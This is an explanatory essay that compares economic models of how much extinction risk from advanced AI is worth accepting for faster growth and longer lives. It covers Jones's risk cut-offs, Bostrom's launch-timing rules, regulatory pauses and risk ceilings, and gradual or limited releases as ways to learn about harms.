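Almost all of this comes from the longer lives. If AI halved the death rate but growth stayed at 2 percent, the cut-off would be 26 percent. If AI brought fast growth and cut the death rate by only a tenth, the cut-off would still nearly double, from 4.9 to 9.7 percent.

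For an individual, dying of cancer and dying in an AI disaster are the same loss, so a planner can trade one risk against the other directly. Bostrom's case for accepting a high risk relies on the same trade. However, the result requires AI to deliver the cures, and the planner should not count cures that would arrive just as soon without it.

### Rich and poor

Poor people have more to gain from growth and might accept more danger to get it. Under Jones's first rule, with γ = 2 and 10 percent growth, the break-even extinction risk is 4 percent a year for a person who consumes $20,000 a year and about 0.8 percent for a person who consumes $80,000. At γ = 1, the gap is much smaller, at 1.9 and 1.5 percent.

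The formula fails for the very poor. At γ = 2, it assigns negative utility to anyone who consumes less than about $5,700 a year, which implies that such a life is worse than death. Jones chose the numbers to fit average Americans, so they may show which way rich and poor differ, but they cannot be used to set an acceptable risk for the world.

Attitudes to risk matter as well as income. In an interview for SIEPR's *At what point do we decide AI's risks outweigh its promise?*, Jones said that the entrepreneurs who design AI systems may tolerate more risk than the average person. If an entrepreneur has a γ of 1 and the public has a γ of 2, the entrepreneur's cut-off for fast growth is about seven times the public's.

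Jones also assumes that everyone shares equally in AI's benefits. Readers of a forum post, *Chad Jones paper modeling AI and x risk vs growth*, called this naive. Suppose AI gave half the population infinite consumption and the other half only ordinary growth. At γ = 2, the cut-off would be 3.7 percent instead of 7.1 percent, because even infinite consumption for one half can't make up for what the other half misses.

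### Caring more about the future

A planner who cares more about the future may accept either much less risk or much more. Suppose AI brings infinite consumption but not longer lives. When Jones lowers the discount rate from 2 percent to 0.55 percent, the cut-off at γ = 2 falls from 7.1 to 3.1 percent, and the acceptable risk approaches zero as the discount rate does. This happens because ordinary growth would eventually make people nearly as well off, so AI only brings those riches forward, while extinction would end the whole future.

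If AI also halves the death rate, the lower discount rate raises the cut-off from 30 to 91 percent. The model keeps births per person constant, so fewer deaths permanently raise annual population growth by half a percentage point. A planner who barely discounts the future gives the additional people enormous weight.

Jones tests this assumption with a world where the same number of people are born every year. Doubling life expectancy then doubles the population once, and a planner who does not discount would accept a risk of up to 50 percent. He concludes that the assumption about births is unimportant, but it accounts for much of the difference between 50 and 91 percent.

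According to Houlden, a later version of the model separates the rate at which people discount their own lives from the rate at which a planner discounts future generations. If people discount their own lives at 1 percent a year, a lifetime is worth 1/(1% + 1%), or 50 years, at today's death rate of 1 percent, and 1/(1% + 0.5%), or about 67 years, at half that rate. The cut-off is 1 − 50/67, or 25 percent. In slides from July 2025, Jones also gave 25 percent and added that a large risk remains acceptable even if the planner does not discount future generations.

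All these totals treat a larger population as a gain in itself, which some moral theories reject. harsimony tries several ways of valuing population growth, assuming that AI raises it from 1 to 2 percent a year:

| How the planner values population | Acceptable risk |
|---|---|
| Jones's original model | 30% |
| Original model, with faster population growth | 52% |
| Logarithm of population | 36% |
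| Value of extra people falls faster still | 8% |

The 36 percent figure is hard to interpret because harsimony sets today's population to 1. The logarithm of 1 is zero, so the people alive today count for nothing at the start.

### Extinction and partial disasters

Jones's planner treats a 10 percent chance that everyone dies like the certain death of 10 percent of the population, because each person has the same chance of dying in both cases. Jones acknowledges that many people disagree and that their view could lead to lower cut-offs. After a disaster that killed a tenth of humanity, the survivors could rebuild and have children.

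A planner could add a penalty for extinction on top of the lives lost. If the penalty equals the full value of life without AI, the cut-off for fast growth at γ = 2 falls from 4.9 to 2.5 percent. A penalty nine times as large lowers the cut-off to about 0.5 percent.

### Slow benefits and a small head start

Jones (2026) later questioned the assumption that fast growth begins at once, arguing in *A.I. and Our Economic Future* that the tasks AI cannot yet do will hold back the economy. According to Jones's slides from May 2026, software makes up about 2 percent of American output, so even an infinite supply of it would make the country only about 2 percent richer. The economy's dependence on a chain of tasks could also speed up the harm, because an attacker needs to break only one link.

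Conversable Economist's *Growth effects of AI modest for a decade or two at least* (2026) bases the conclusion in its title on the essay. If the risk comes immediately but the 10 percent growth starts only after 20 years, the cut-off at γ = 2 falls from 4.9 to about 2.3 percent.

The cut-offs also compare using AI with never using it. In a race, safe developers eventually build the same AI, so skipping precautions only makes it arrive sooner. The next table applies Jones's formula and values to the choice between skipping precautions and waiting for safe developers. It assumes that safe development carries no risk of extinction and that AI brings 10 percent growth when it arrives.

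| Time saved by unsafe development | γ = 1.01 | γ = 2 | γ = 3 | γ = 2, death rate halved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 0.7% | 0.2% | 0.1% | 0.6% |
| 5 years | 3.4% | 0.9% | 0.5% | 3.1% |
| 10 years | 6.4% | 1.6% | 0.8% | 5.8% |
| Safe developers never build it | 35% | 4.9% | 1.9% | 29% |

A planner who would accept a 29 percent risk to obtain AI's medical benefits at all should accept only a 0.6 percent risk to obtain them a year earlier. The discounted version of the race model gave a risk threshold of about 3 percent for saving a year, but in that model a disaster destroyed only the developers' prize.

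### Making AI safer before using it

Jones treats the risk as fixed when he calculates his cut-offs. He notes that if safety work can reduce the risk, the planner may do better to delay AI until the risk stops falling, and only then apply the cut-off.

Houlden tested a six-month pause before an AI that brings 30 percent growth and a 1 percent yearly risk. He assumed the pause would lower that risk to 0.95 or 0.9 percent. The pause raised welfare only when γ was low and either the discount rate was low or the risk fell to 0.9 percent. In the other cases, the delay reduced welfare by more than the added safety raised it.

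He then let the planner choose the length of the pause, with the risk falling by 10 or 20 percent with each year of waiting. Some of the best pauses were long, including one of 13 years that reduced the yearly risk to 0.27 percent, after which the planner used AI for much longer. In the original results, the best choice at higher values of γ was not to pause, but in August 2025 Houlden reported an error that had sometimes made the code miss the best choice overall. The corrected code finds worthwhile pauses that the original missed.

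### How much to spend on reducing the risk

An AI that brings fast growth with a 3 percent risk of extinction passes Jones's test at γ = 2. But halving that risk would be worth about five years of today's consumption per person if we count future people as Jones does, so the planner should still pay for any precaution that halves it for less.

In his 2025 paper on spending, Jones assumes that people will build AI and asks how much they should spend to make it safer. He starts with a 1 percent risk of extinction in ten years. Safety spending can remove at most half of this risk, and spending an entire year's economic output would remove half of the removable part. The best policy is to spend 15.8 percent of output every year for the decade, which lowers the risk to 0.67 percent. This calculation gives no weight to future generations, and even modest concern for them raises the best level of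 spending to 29.5 percent of output.

Jones does not know how well safety spending works, so he ran 10 million simulations with different assumptions. On average, the best amount to spend was 8.1 percent of output. In about a third of the simulations it was zero, because the risk was very small or spending did little to reduce it. In the main example, for instance, the best amount would fall to zero if spending were a fifth as effective.

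The average depends on the ranges Jones chose, such as a risk between 0 and 2 percent, and he has no direct evidence of how much a dollar of safety spending reduces the risk. He compares the results with the Covid-19 pandemic, when Americans gave up nearly 4 percent of output in response to a disease with a death rate of about 0.3 percent. But he adds that there is little reason to think 4 percent was the right amount.

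Shulman and Thornley also argue in *Longtermism's Limited Role* that ordinary cost-benefit analysis supports much more government spending on preventing catastrophes, without any special concern for the distant future. Jones told Gilson (2026) that the right amount is "way bigger than anything we're spending now". His model suggests spending at least 1 percent of American output, or more than $310 billion a year. In his May 2026 slides, he calls a third of that, about $100 billion, easy to justify, and asks whether a tax on AI chips should pay for safety work.

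## Proceeding now or waiting for better safety

An AI that passes Jones's test may still be worth delaying until it is less dangerous. A patient might be right to accept an operation with a 10 percent risk of death if the only alternative were no operation, but should wait if a better surgeon could do it next month with a 3 percent risk.

Bostrom, who compares superintelligence to such an operation, calculates how long people should wait for it. He counts only people who are already alive, and waiting has a downside for them because some die every year.

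### The now-or-never answer

Bostrom's simplest calculation leaves waiting out and compares launching superintelligence today with never launching it. People alive today have about 40 years left on average. He assumes that a successful superintelligence would keep everyone's death rate at that of a healthy 20-year-old in a rich country, about 0.07 percent a year. At that rate, people would live another 1,400 years on average. If the launch has a probability p of killing everyone, it lengthens expected life when

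(1 − p) × 1,400 > 40

Proceeding increases people's expected years of life if the risk of disaster is below about 97 percent. At 97 percent, they would exchange 40 years of life for a 3 percent chance of 1,400 years, which averages 42.

The result depends heavily on the 1,400-year figure. If success added only 20 years, for a total of 60, the same formula would give a cut-off of 1 − 40/60, or 33 percent. Bostrom also considers a future in which each year of life is twice as good as now, which raises the two cut-offs to 98.6 and 67 percent.

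### When to stop waiting

Suppose life after a successful launch is so long that a person cares only about reaching it. That requires staying alive until the launch and then surviving it. Let m be the yearly death rate, p the risk of disaster at launch, and k the proportional rate at which safety work reduces that risk.

In a year of waiting, a fraction m of people die. Only a share 1 − p of them would have survived an immediate launch, so the wait costs m(1 − p). It also lowers the risk by kp. Waiting is worthwhile as long as kp is larger than m(1 − p), and the two are equal when

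p = m/(m + k)

If people have an average of 40 years left to live, their death rate is 2.5 percent a year. If the risk of disaster falls by 10 percent a year, they should launch the AI when that risk reaches 2.5/(2.5 + 10), or 20 percent. From a starting risk of 50 percent, that takes about nine years.

| Years until launch | Chance of living until launch | Risk at launch | Chance of reaching the long life |
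|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 50% | 50% |
| 5 | 88% | 30% | 61% |
| 9 | 80% | 20% | 64% |
| 20 | 61% | 7% | 57% |
| 40 | 37% | 1% | 36% |

A launch after 40 years would be almost safe. But it would give people alive today a worse chance of living through it than an immediate launch with a 50 percent risk of disaster, because nearly two-thirds of them would already have died.

This rule simplifies by giving no value to the years people live before the launch and by assuming that everyone knows the risk and how fast it is falling. Bostrom's own formula does count the years before the launch. With the same inputs, it puts the launch at 9.4 years, when the risk is about 19 percent.

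Both versions also assume a constant death rate, which overstates deaths in the near future. Bostrom's figure of 170,000 deaths a day is only about 0.8 percent of the world's population a year. At that rate, the rule gives a launch at 7 percent after a 19-year wait. People alive today will die at a higher rate as they age, so a realistic wait would be between 9 and 19 years.

Bostrom cites an earlier timing model, published by Damon Binder in 2021, that applies the same reasoning to the survival of humanity. The model includes the yearly probability that something other than AI, such as a nuclear war or an engineered pandemic, destroys humanity. If that probability is 0.1 percent and the risk from AI falls by 10 percent a year, humanity should wait to launch AI until its risk is about 1 percent. If the risk starts at 50 percent, the wait is 39 years.

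Better safety can backfire because individuals would accept up to a 20 percent risk of disaster at launch, while humanity as a whole would accept only 1 percent. Suppose a new technique lowers the risk from 30 to 15 percent. A developer who cares mainly about people's own lifetimes would now launch, even though waiting would give humanity a better chance of survival.

### Fast and slow safety progress

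The best wait depends on how dangerous the system is at the start and how fast safety improves. These are some of Bostrom's results:

| Yearly fall in risk | Starting risk 5% | Starting risk 20% | Starting risk 50% | Starting risk 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | Launch now | Launch now | Launch now | Launch now |
| 1% | Launch now | Launch now | Launch now | 14 years |
| 10% | Launch now | 8 months | 9.4 years | 13.8 years |
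| 50% | 7 months | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.6 years |
| 90% | 8 months | 1.3 years | 1.7 years | 1.9 years |
| 99% | 6 months | 9.5 months | 1 year | 1.1 years |

Very slow safety progress favours an early launch because waiting achieves little. If the risk starts at 50 percent and falls by 1 percent of its current level each year, waiting a year lowers it by half a percentage point. Meanwhile 2.5 percent of people die, half of whom would have survived the launch, so the expected loss from waiting is more than twice the expected gain.

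Very fast safety progress also keeps the wait short, because the risk soon becomes small. If the risk falls by 90 percent a year, a 50 percent risk drops to 5 percent after one year and 0.5 percent after two. The wait is longest when the starting risk is high and safety improves slowly, but still fast enough to be worth waiting for.

The advice to launch at once if safety research is nearly useless should be trusted only as far as the evidence that the research is nearly useless. A planner who is unsure has a further reason to wait, because a year or two of research would show how fast the risk is falling.

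### Discounting and a better life

Most of the 1,400 years are far in the future, so discounting sharply reduces the value of success. At a discount rate of 3 percent a year, 1,400 expected years are worth about 33 years today, and 40 expected years are worth about 18. Bostrom's formulas then give a now-or-never cut-off of 44 percent instead of 97 percent.

Discounting future years also lengthens the best wait, because a disaster would take away near years that still count almost fully, while success would mostly add distant years that count for little. When the risk starts at 50 percent and falls by 10 percent a year, discounting raises the best wait from 9.4 to 11.3 years. If the risk falls by only 1 percent a year, Bostrom finds that people should launch at once without discounting but wait 29 years at a 3 percent discount rate.

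If superintelligence also makes life much better, discounting can have the opposite effect, because impatient people want the better life sooner. At a 3 percent discount rate, a life twice as good shortens the 11.3-year wait to 6.7 years. But there is a limit to how far a better life can justify haste. With the discount rate written as r, the highest risk at which an immediate launch can be best is

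p = (m + r)/(m + r + k)

This is the simple launch rule with the discount rate added to the death rate. With m at 2.5 percent, r at 3 percent and k at 10 percent, the risk threshold for launching is about 35 percent. So if the risk is 50 percent today, people should wait a few years, however wonderful life would be afterwards, because waiting improves their chance of reaching it.

Bostrom also allows for people who value each extra year less as their lives get longer. He uses a risk aversion of 0.26, applied to years of life instead of money. This lengthens the wait from 6.7 to 8.4 years, and people would then launch at a risk of 21 percent.

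### A pause once the system exists

In these calculations, safety improves at a steady pace. Bostrom thinks it would improve fastest just after developers have built a system capable of superintelligence, because researchers could then study that system and use it in their work. Before that, they can only study weaker systems and guess which lessons will apply to the more capable one.

In one of Bostrom's scenarios, the system already exists, and safety work reduces the risk at a rate of 70 percent a year for the first 3.6 months, then 25 percent for a year, 5 percent for five years and 2 percent after that. A starting risk of 50 percent would fall to about 35 percent after 3.6 months and 26 percent after another year. The next five years would only lower it to 20 percent. He finds that the best pause is 1.3 years, so the system would launch at a risk of about 26 percent.

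He then supposes that the system is five years away but that developers could build it sooner. If the risk is 50 percent and safety work would reduce it by only 5 percent a year before the system is built, they should build it immediately and pause for 1.3 years before launching it. He sums up this strategy as "swift to harbor, slow to berth".

The strategy depends on two assumptions that Bostrom has no measurements to support. One is that safety research speeds up greatly once the system exists. The other is that a disaster can happen only at launch, so building the system and keeping it in a laboratory adds no danger.

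Developers also have to be able to pause. Bostrom estimates that the leading developer is only a few months ahead, which is less than the 1.3-year pause. A company that speeds up now because it plans to pause later may be unable to do so because its rivals are too close behind.

A badly timed or badly enforced pause could do harm. Work might move to less careful countries or into secret military programmes. Chips and algorithms might keep improving, so that AI advances suddenly when the pause ends, or a temporary ban might become permanent. Bostrom sees fewer of these dangers when the leading developer uses its lead to pause, because that pause ends when a competitor catches up. He adds that his analysis does not by itself support any particular policy.

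### Tests that can change the decision

A fixed pause lasts equally long whether or not the system turns out to be safe. Bostrom compares it with a plan that depends on test results. In this version, the system's risk when developers finish it is unknown and could be any of seven equally likely values from 1 to 99 percent. Researchers test the system each time their work cuts the risk by another 20 percent, and the probability of failing equals the risk at that moment.

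A simpler example shows how such a test helps. Suppose a system is equally likely to have a 10 percent or an 80 percent risk of disaster, for an average of 45 percent. It would pass the test nine times out of ten if its risk is 10 percent, and two times out of ten if its risk is 80 percent. After a pass, the average risk drops to about 23 percent. After a failure, it rises to about 72 percent. A developer who would launch at a 30 percent risk but not at 45 percent should launch after a pass and keep working after a failure.

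Tests can shorten or lengthen the average wait. In one of Bostrom's scenarios, the best fixed pause is 6.3 years, and testing reduces the average wait to 4.2 years. The average risk at launch rises from 15 to 17 percent, but people are better off because they don't wait years for a system that was already fairly safe. In another scenario, testing lengthens the average wait from 1.5 to 3 years and lowers the risk from 15 to 11.5 percent.

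The gains from testing are small, at most about 4 percent of expected utility, partly because the tests are weak. A system with a 20 percent risk passes four times out of five, so one pass is weak evidence that the risk is 10 percent instead. Tests are also worthless if the developer would launch regardless of the result. All of these tests happen before launch, whereas a gradual release could also reveal harm in use.

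### Objections to Bostrom's model

In *Full speed ahead!*, Haggstrom points out that Bostrom's focus on people alive today is surprising, given his long-standing concern for future generations. Haggstrom worries that policymakers will treat Bostrom's results as advice, while Bostrom can say that he was only exploring one moral view.

Bostrom warns that other important factors would affect which timing is best overall. He planned a companion analysis that counts future generations but set it aside and says he may never write it. He told critics that he would not defend the narrower view as correct, but that it can be useful to study a complicated moral question one part at a time.

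Even modest concern for future people favors a longer wait. Under the simple launch rule, the best timing is to wait nine years, which gives people alive today a 64 percent chance of reaching the long life, with a 20 percent risk at launch. If they would give up a tenth of that chance for the sake of later generations, they could wait about 19 years, and the risk would fall to about 7 percent.

Bostrom's planner, like Jones's, treats a given chance that everyone dies as equivalent to the certain death of that share of people. A launch certain to kill 97 percent of humanity would therefore pass the now-or-never test if the other 3 percent then lived for 1,400 years. The model also treats death as the worst outcome, although permanent enslavement by an AI could be worse.

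Haggstrom adds that most people care about more than the length and comfort of their own lives. He doubts that the average person would accept even a 1 percent risk of an AI apocalypse for the chance to live to 1,000. Bostrom does consider concern for relatives, but he expects its effects to roughly cancel out, since old people may want a later launch for their grandchildren's sake and young people an earlier one for their grandparents'. Haggstrom replies that this still leaves out anyone not yet born. He also objects that Bostrom never mentions consent, which is a separate question from which launch date would give people the longest lives.

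Bostrom assumes that successful superintelligence would greatly extend life. He calls 1,400 years a conservative figure because superintelligence might also prevent accidents and infections, and he points out that the cut-off is still 33 percent if success adds only 20 years. But that cut-off applies to a choice between launching now and never launching. When waiting is possible, reducing the gain to 20 years lowers the risk at which his formula favours launching from 19 to about 6 percent. If the risk starts at 50 percent, the wait grows from 9 to about 20 years.

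People might also live longer without superintelligence. If ordinary medicine halved the death rate, the simple launch rule would give 11 percent instead of 20, and the wait would be 15 years instead of nine. Bostrom tests a more extreme case, in which the death rate before launch drops to the level he expects from superintelligence. The best pause for the existing system with a 50 percent risk then lengthens from 1.3 to 6.3 years, or to 15 years if the discount rate is 1.5 percent instead of 3.

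Bostrom expects less advanced AI to reduce deaths only slowly, because new treatments need clinical trials and then time to reach most of the world. He agrees that a breakthrough against ageing in the next few decades could justify a much longer wait, but he gives no probability for one. He told critics that progress in such medicine would be a good way to make waiting more attractive. People would still prefer different dates, and he expects the old, sick and poor to favour an earlier launch.

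### Limiting both risk and delay

Bostrom's planner knows how fast safety work reduces the risk. In *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, Gan (2026) asks what a real regulator, who doesn't know this rate, can promise. The regulator could promise to keep the monthly hazard of losing control of AI below a ceiling, and to set a deadline that limits how late any stage of development may be, so that a rival cannot overtake.

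Gan again starts from the AI Futures Project's 18-month scenario, which has a 75 percent chance of catastrophe. The group estimates that the chance would fall to about 40 percent if outside assessors estimated each company's risk and the government capped it. It also estimates that a rival would need about a year to catch up if the leader stopped.

Gan infers how well safety research works by treating the 40 percent case as a 12-month pause at the start. For that pause to lower the chance from 75 to 40 percent, each month of research at the usual level must remove 8.3 percent of all later hazard. All these figures are judgments, and Gan does not present them as estimates.

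The ceiling is a hazard of 4.9 percent a month for the three companies together. Without any safety research, the final system's hazard would be 57 times this ceiling, so the companies would have to halve it almost six times. Each halving takes 2.9 months if all their computing power goes to safety, so the whole reduction would take about 17 months. They have 30 months, the original 18 plus a year's delay. If safety research is less than 0.57 times as productive as Gan inferred, no plan can satisfy both promises.

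One plan comes close to that limit. For the first 12 months, the companies devote all their computing power to safety, and that computing power quadruples over the year. They can then follow the original development path with an eighth of their computing power instead of half, and use the rest for safety or for customers. Every stage of development arrives exactly one year later than it would have on the original path.

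| Plan | Lowest relative productivity at which it keeps both promises | Chance of catastrophe at the inferred productivity | Loss of customer services over five years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learn for 12 months, then put all spare computing power into safety | 0.69 | 2% | 13% |
| Learn for 12 months, then return to the usual safety share | 1.08 | 9% | 4.7% |
| Learn for 7.5 months, then put 40% into safety | 1.00 | 8% | 4.1% |

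If safety research is only 0.69 times as productive as Gan inferred, the first plan still keeps the chance of catastrophe to 8 percent. Customers get nothing from the companies until month 30. Gan does not convert lost services into an equivalent risk, but as a rough comparison, giving up 13 percent of five years' services to lower the chance of catastrophe by 67 percentage points is worthwhile if a catastrophe would do more harm than losing about a fifth of those services.

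Better evidence about the productivity of safety research would be valuable. A regulator who has to allow for a productivity as low as 0.69 needs the first plan. If evidence ruled out anything below the inferred productivity, the regulator could choose the third plan instead, which gives up less than a third as much in services.

The ceiling alone offers much weaker protection than the plans do. A hazard of 4.9 percent a month for 30 months would add up to a 77 percent chance of catastrophe. The chance is lower under the plans because the hazard stays well below the ceiling for most of that time. Gan also assumes that assessors can measure the hazard and that companies obey the rules.

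Gan's results favour an earlier pause than Bostrom's do. In Gan's model, danger comes from operating each system and from developing the next one, and three-quarters of it falls in the last three months before the final system is complete. A 12-month pause at the start that redirects the freed computing power to safety lowers the chance of catastrophe from 75 to 15 percent. By month 16, a pause with only the usual safety research does more harm than good, because the current system is already dangerous and there is little later danger left to prevent.

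A later pause is better than an early one if stronger systems make safety research more productive and early lessons go out of date. When Gan assumes that productivity triples during development and half of the early knowledge is lost, the best pause starts after nine months. It lowers the chance of catastrophe to 27 percent, compared with 30 percent for a pause at the start. Bostrom's advice to hurry and then pause therefore depends on how well safety lessons from today's systems carry over to later ones, and on whether those later systems are safe to have around while researchers study them.

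In both models, delay helps only if safety research achieves something in the meantime. Otherwise, companies that spread the same AI progress over 30 months instead of 18 just operate dangerous systems for longer, which Gan finds raises the chance of catastrophe by 5.4 percentage points.

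## Irreversible harm and learning from gradual adoption

Waiting allows time for safety research, which lowers the danger. It can also let people find out whether a danger exists at all. This information can make waiting worthwhile even when going ahead has a positive expected value, provided that a mistake would be permanent.

### The value of keeping options open

Suppose a technology brings society a benefit of 10 a year if it is harmless and a loss of 30 a year if it is harmful, and there is a 20 percent chance that it is harmful. Its expected value is 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 30, or 2 a year, so it passes the basic test. At a discount rate of 5 percent, adopting it now and keeping it forever is worth 42.

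Now suppose nobody can reverse the adoption, but within a year everyone will know whether the technology is harmful. A planner who waits gives up an expected 2 in the first year and then adopts only if the technology is harmless. An 80 percent chance of receiving 10 every year, starting next year, is worth 160 today, almost four times as much as adopting at once.

Economists call the difference, 118, the option value of waiting. The planner in this example cares only about the average result, so this value doesn't come from risk aversion. Waiting a year would still be slightly better even if it had only a 2 percent chance of exposing a harmful technology.

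The option value of waiting disappears if the planner can withdraw the technology. Adopting it now and withdrawing it after a year if it proves harmful is worth 162, slightly more than waiting.

### A model with many sectors

In *Regulating Transformative Technologies* (2024), the economists Daron Acemoglu and Todd Lensman apply this reasoning to an economy with many sectors, each of which can use an old technology or a new one that improves faster. The new technology may turn out to have very harmful uses, an outcome they call a disaster. If it happens, every sector using the new technology suffers damage, and some of these sectors cannot switch back to the old one. The damage grows in proportion to the technology's power, because a more capable system does more harm when people misuse it.

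Nobody knows at the start whether a disaster is coming, but each year without one makes it less likely. In the paper's main example, the initial probability is 20 percent, and if a disaster is coming, it takes 20 years on average to arrive. Within 20 years, 63 percent of harmful technologies would have caused a disaster, so if none has happened by then, the probability that one is coming has fallen to about 8 percent. After 40 years without a disaster, it is about 3 percent.

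Before a disaster, a sector can start or stop using the new technology freely. The planner can therefore decide year by year, and a sector should use the new technology when

new output − old output > h × η × L

The left-hand side is the immediate gain in output. On the right, h is the probability that a disaster is coming multiplied by the rate at which it would arrive. With the figures above, h is 20 percent of 5 percent, or 1 percent a year. η is the probability that the sector cannot switch back, and L is the lasting loss if it can't.

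This loss has two parts. The sector loses the output it would have had from the old technology, and it is left with a new technology that does more damage than it produces. An amount that grows at a rate g forever, discounted at a rate r, is worth the amount divided by r − g. So the loss is

L = old output/(r − old growth rate) + (damage − new output)/(r − new growth rate)

The formula applies when the damage is at least as large as the new technology's output.

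### Why greater promise can call for more patience

Suppose a sector produces 100 a year with the old technology and 130 with the new one. A disaster would cause damage of 150 a year, leaving the sector with a net loss of 20 a year if it kept using the new technology. The old technology improves by 2 percent a year, the discount rate is 5 percent, and the sector has a 50 percent chance of being unable to switch back. If the chance of a disaster is 1 percent a year, each year's use carries a 0.5 percent chance of permanent loss.

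| | New technology grows by 4% | New technology grows by 4.5% |
|---|---|---|
| Gain from a year's use | 30 | 30 |
| Lost output from the old technology | 3,333 | 3,333 |
| Lasting net damage | 2,000 | 4,000 |
| Total loss if the sector cannot switch back | 5,333 | 7,333 |
| Expected loss from a year's use | 26.7 | 36.7 |
| Best decision | Adopt | Wait |

The extra half a point of growth doubles the lasting net damage, because the gap between the discount rate and the growth rate shrinks from 1 point to 0.5. At a growth rate of 4.9 percent, the expected loss from a year's use would be 117. The gain stays at 30 because the sector gives up only one year's extra output by waiting a year. The technology keeps improving in the meantime, and the sector can adopt the better version later.

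In this example, the sector should wait only about a year and a half. If no disaster has occurred by then, the new technology's advantage has grown and the probability of a disaster has fallen enough to justify adoption. A sector with damage of 140 instead of 150 should adopt at once, even at the higher growth rate. Since damage differs between sectors, the best course for the whole economy is a gradual rollout that starts where a disaster would do the least harm.

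The rollout can be very slow. Using a discount rate of 4 percent and damage between one and five times a sector's output in their main example, Acemoglu and Lensman find that full adoption takes about 40 years if the new technology grows by 2.6 percent a year and almost 60 years if it grows by 3.8 percent. The earlier stages in the table come from their formula.

| Stage of adoption | 2.6% growth | 3.8% growth |
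|---|---|---|
| First sector | 18 years | 9 years |
| Half of all sectors | 35 years | 48 years |
| All sectors | About 40 years | Almost 60 years |

The faster technology reaches its first sectors sooner, because both technologies start equally good and the faster one gains a useful lead earlier. It then spreads more slowly, since the remaining sectors are those where a disaster would do the most damage.

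The result holds only if the damage grows with the technology. Acemoglu and Lensman show in their *Online Appendix* (2024) that faster growth speeds up adoption if the damage is a fixed amount. In the sector above, with damage fixed at 150 a year, output would eventually outgrow the damage. The expected loss from a year's use would be only about 5, and slightly less if growth rose from 4 to 4.5 percent. Faster growth also favours adoption in sectors where the damage is proportional but smaller than the new technology's output.

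The paradox also requires harm that lasts a very long time. At 4.5 percent growth, half of the 4,000 in lasting net damage comes from harm more than 138 years in the future. If every sector could switch back after 50 years, the expected loss from a year's use would be about 17 and the sector should adopt, at either growth rate. The paradox therefore applies to harms such as a permanent loss of control, and much less to those that a society could repair within a few decades.

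Another assumption in the model is that the new technology improves at the same rate whether or not anyone uses it. If developers in an AI race need income and experience from today's systems to build better ones, a delay also postpones later improvements, and the loss from waiting is more than one year's output.

### Harms that only use reveals

Acemoglu and Lensman assume that society learns about a disaster at the same speed however many sectors use the technology. They argue that people can often recognise potential misuses before a technology is widespread. In *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption*, Joshua Gans (2024; not the Gan who modelled the race between AI companies) objects that many harms appear only in use. He calls learning that doesn't depend on adoption "lab learning" and learning through use "learning by doing".

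Both sides use schools as an example. Acemoglu and Lensman warn that once schools rely on language models, it may be impossible to remove the models, even if they clearly harm learning. Gans points out that a laboratory test could show that AI makes students' work harder to assess, but not how teachers and students would adapt over several years. A pause in which nobody uses the technology would not show this either.

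AI companies make a similar argument. Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles (2026), in *Regulating Artificial Intelligence*, quote OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, who believes that the risks are real and that "the only way to appropriately address them is to ship product and learn".

In the opening example, a planner who can learn only through use gains nothing by waiting. The gamble is the same a year later, but the delay lowers its value today from 42 to 40. If the planner can also withdraw the technology, a one-year trial is worthwhile even when the technology is probably harmful, as long as the chance of harm is below 87.5 percent. The planner loses 30 in the trial year if the technology is harmful, but gains 10 a year from then on if it is harmless.

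If adoption is permanent, starting with more of the economy teaches the planner more but also commits more of the economy to a technology that may be harmful. Gans assumes that the chance of discovering a harm equals the share of the economy that uses the technology. With a 20 percent chance of harm, the best plan in the example is to start with about half the economy and expand to the rest if no harm appears. This plan is worth 71, compared with 42 for adopting everywhere at once.

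Learning by doing therefore leads an optimistic planner to adopt less at first and a pessimistic one to adopt more. Without any learning, the planner should adopt everywhere if the chance of harm is below 25 percent and nowhere if it is above that. With learning, the best plan is to start with about half the economy, whether the chance of harm is 20 percent or 28 percent.

### The assumption that decides between them

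The two sides disagree about whether information comes from the passage of time or from using the technology. The right time to start also depends on whether anyone can withdraw the technology later. The next table gives the highest chance of harm at which the planner in the example should start using it now, at least in part of the economy. It assumes that the planner decides today and once more in a year, and that a year of either waiting or full use reveals whether the technology is harmful.

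| | Adoption is permanent | The planner can withdraw the technology |
|---|---|---|
| Waiting reveals the harm | 1.6% | 25% |
| Only use reveals the harm | 31% | 87.5% |

The benefits and damages are the same in all four cases, but the acceptable chance of harm ranges from 1.6 to 87.5 percent. An ordinary expected-value test, which ignores learning, would set the limit at 25 percent in every case. A developer who treats a permanent decision as now-or-never could therefore accept about 16 times too much risk if waiting a year would have revealed the harm.

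Harms differ in whether testing before release can reveal them. A developer can test whether a model is able to break into computer systems before releasing it, so waiting for the results is useful. The effect of AI on jobs, schools or elections depends on how millions of people respond, which a laboratory can't reproduce. Gans notes that testing before release works well for drugs and buildings, where test conditions resemble those in use.

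The figure of 87.5 percent applies only if the first year's harm is limited and a withdrawal ends it, because nobody can learn from a disaster that kills everyone. Gans is mainly concerned with harms like misinformation, job losses and cyberattacks, and Economic Policy's *Learning about potential harms from artificial intelligence* describes the case for delay he is answering as one about non-existential risks. His argument therefore gives little support for skipping precautions against extinction.

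The other model's optimistic conclusion calls for similar caution. Years without a disaster are reassuring only if one would probably have happened by then if the technology were dangerous. If the danger begins only when AI becomes much more capable, ten safe years with weaker systems are little evidence that the next year will be safe.

### Learning from a limited release

Releasing a system in stages can provide information from its use while exposing fewer people to harm. In his opinion piece *The Right Way to Regulate AI* (2024), Gans recommends small-scale experiments instead of a pause, so that people can find harms while they can still limit the damage.

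How well this works depends on how much a small trial reveals. Guerreiro and colleagues assume that the chance of learning something rises quickly with the first users and more slowly after that. In one version of their formula, the chance is the square root of the share of users, so a trial with 1 percent of users has a 10 percent chance of revealing a harm, and one with 25 percent has a 50 percent chance. In the opening example with permanent adoption, this formula lowers the best first stage from 51 to 34 percent of the economy and raises the plan's value from 71 to 87. If a tiny trial revealed everything, the value would approach 160, the same as if waiting alone revealed the truth.

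In the first section's example, the value of a release to selected partners came only from reducing the probability of failure. This precaution is worth more if it also gives the company time to cancel a harmful product before everyone depends on it.

Guerreiro and colleagues propose that a regulator first decide whether a system needs a limited trial and then use the results to approve or withdraw it. They prefer this to a tax on expected harm because developers may be more optimistic than the public, and a regulator who can't observe developers' beliefs can't set the right tax. As a real example, they cite Project Glasswing, in which Anthropic limited the release of its Claude Mythos model in April 2026. They describe the limited release as a way to learn about the model's risks before wider use.

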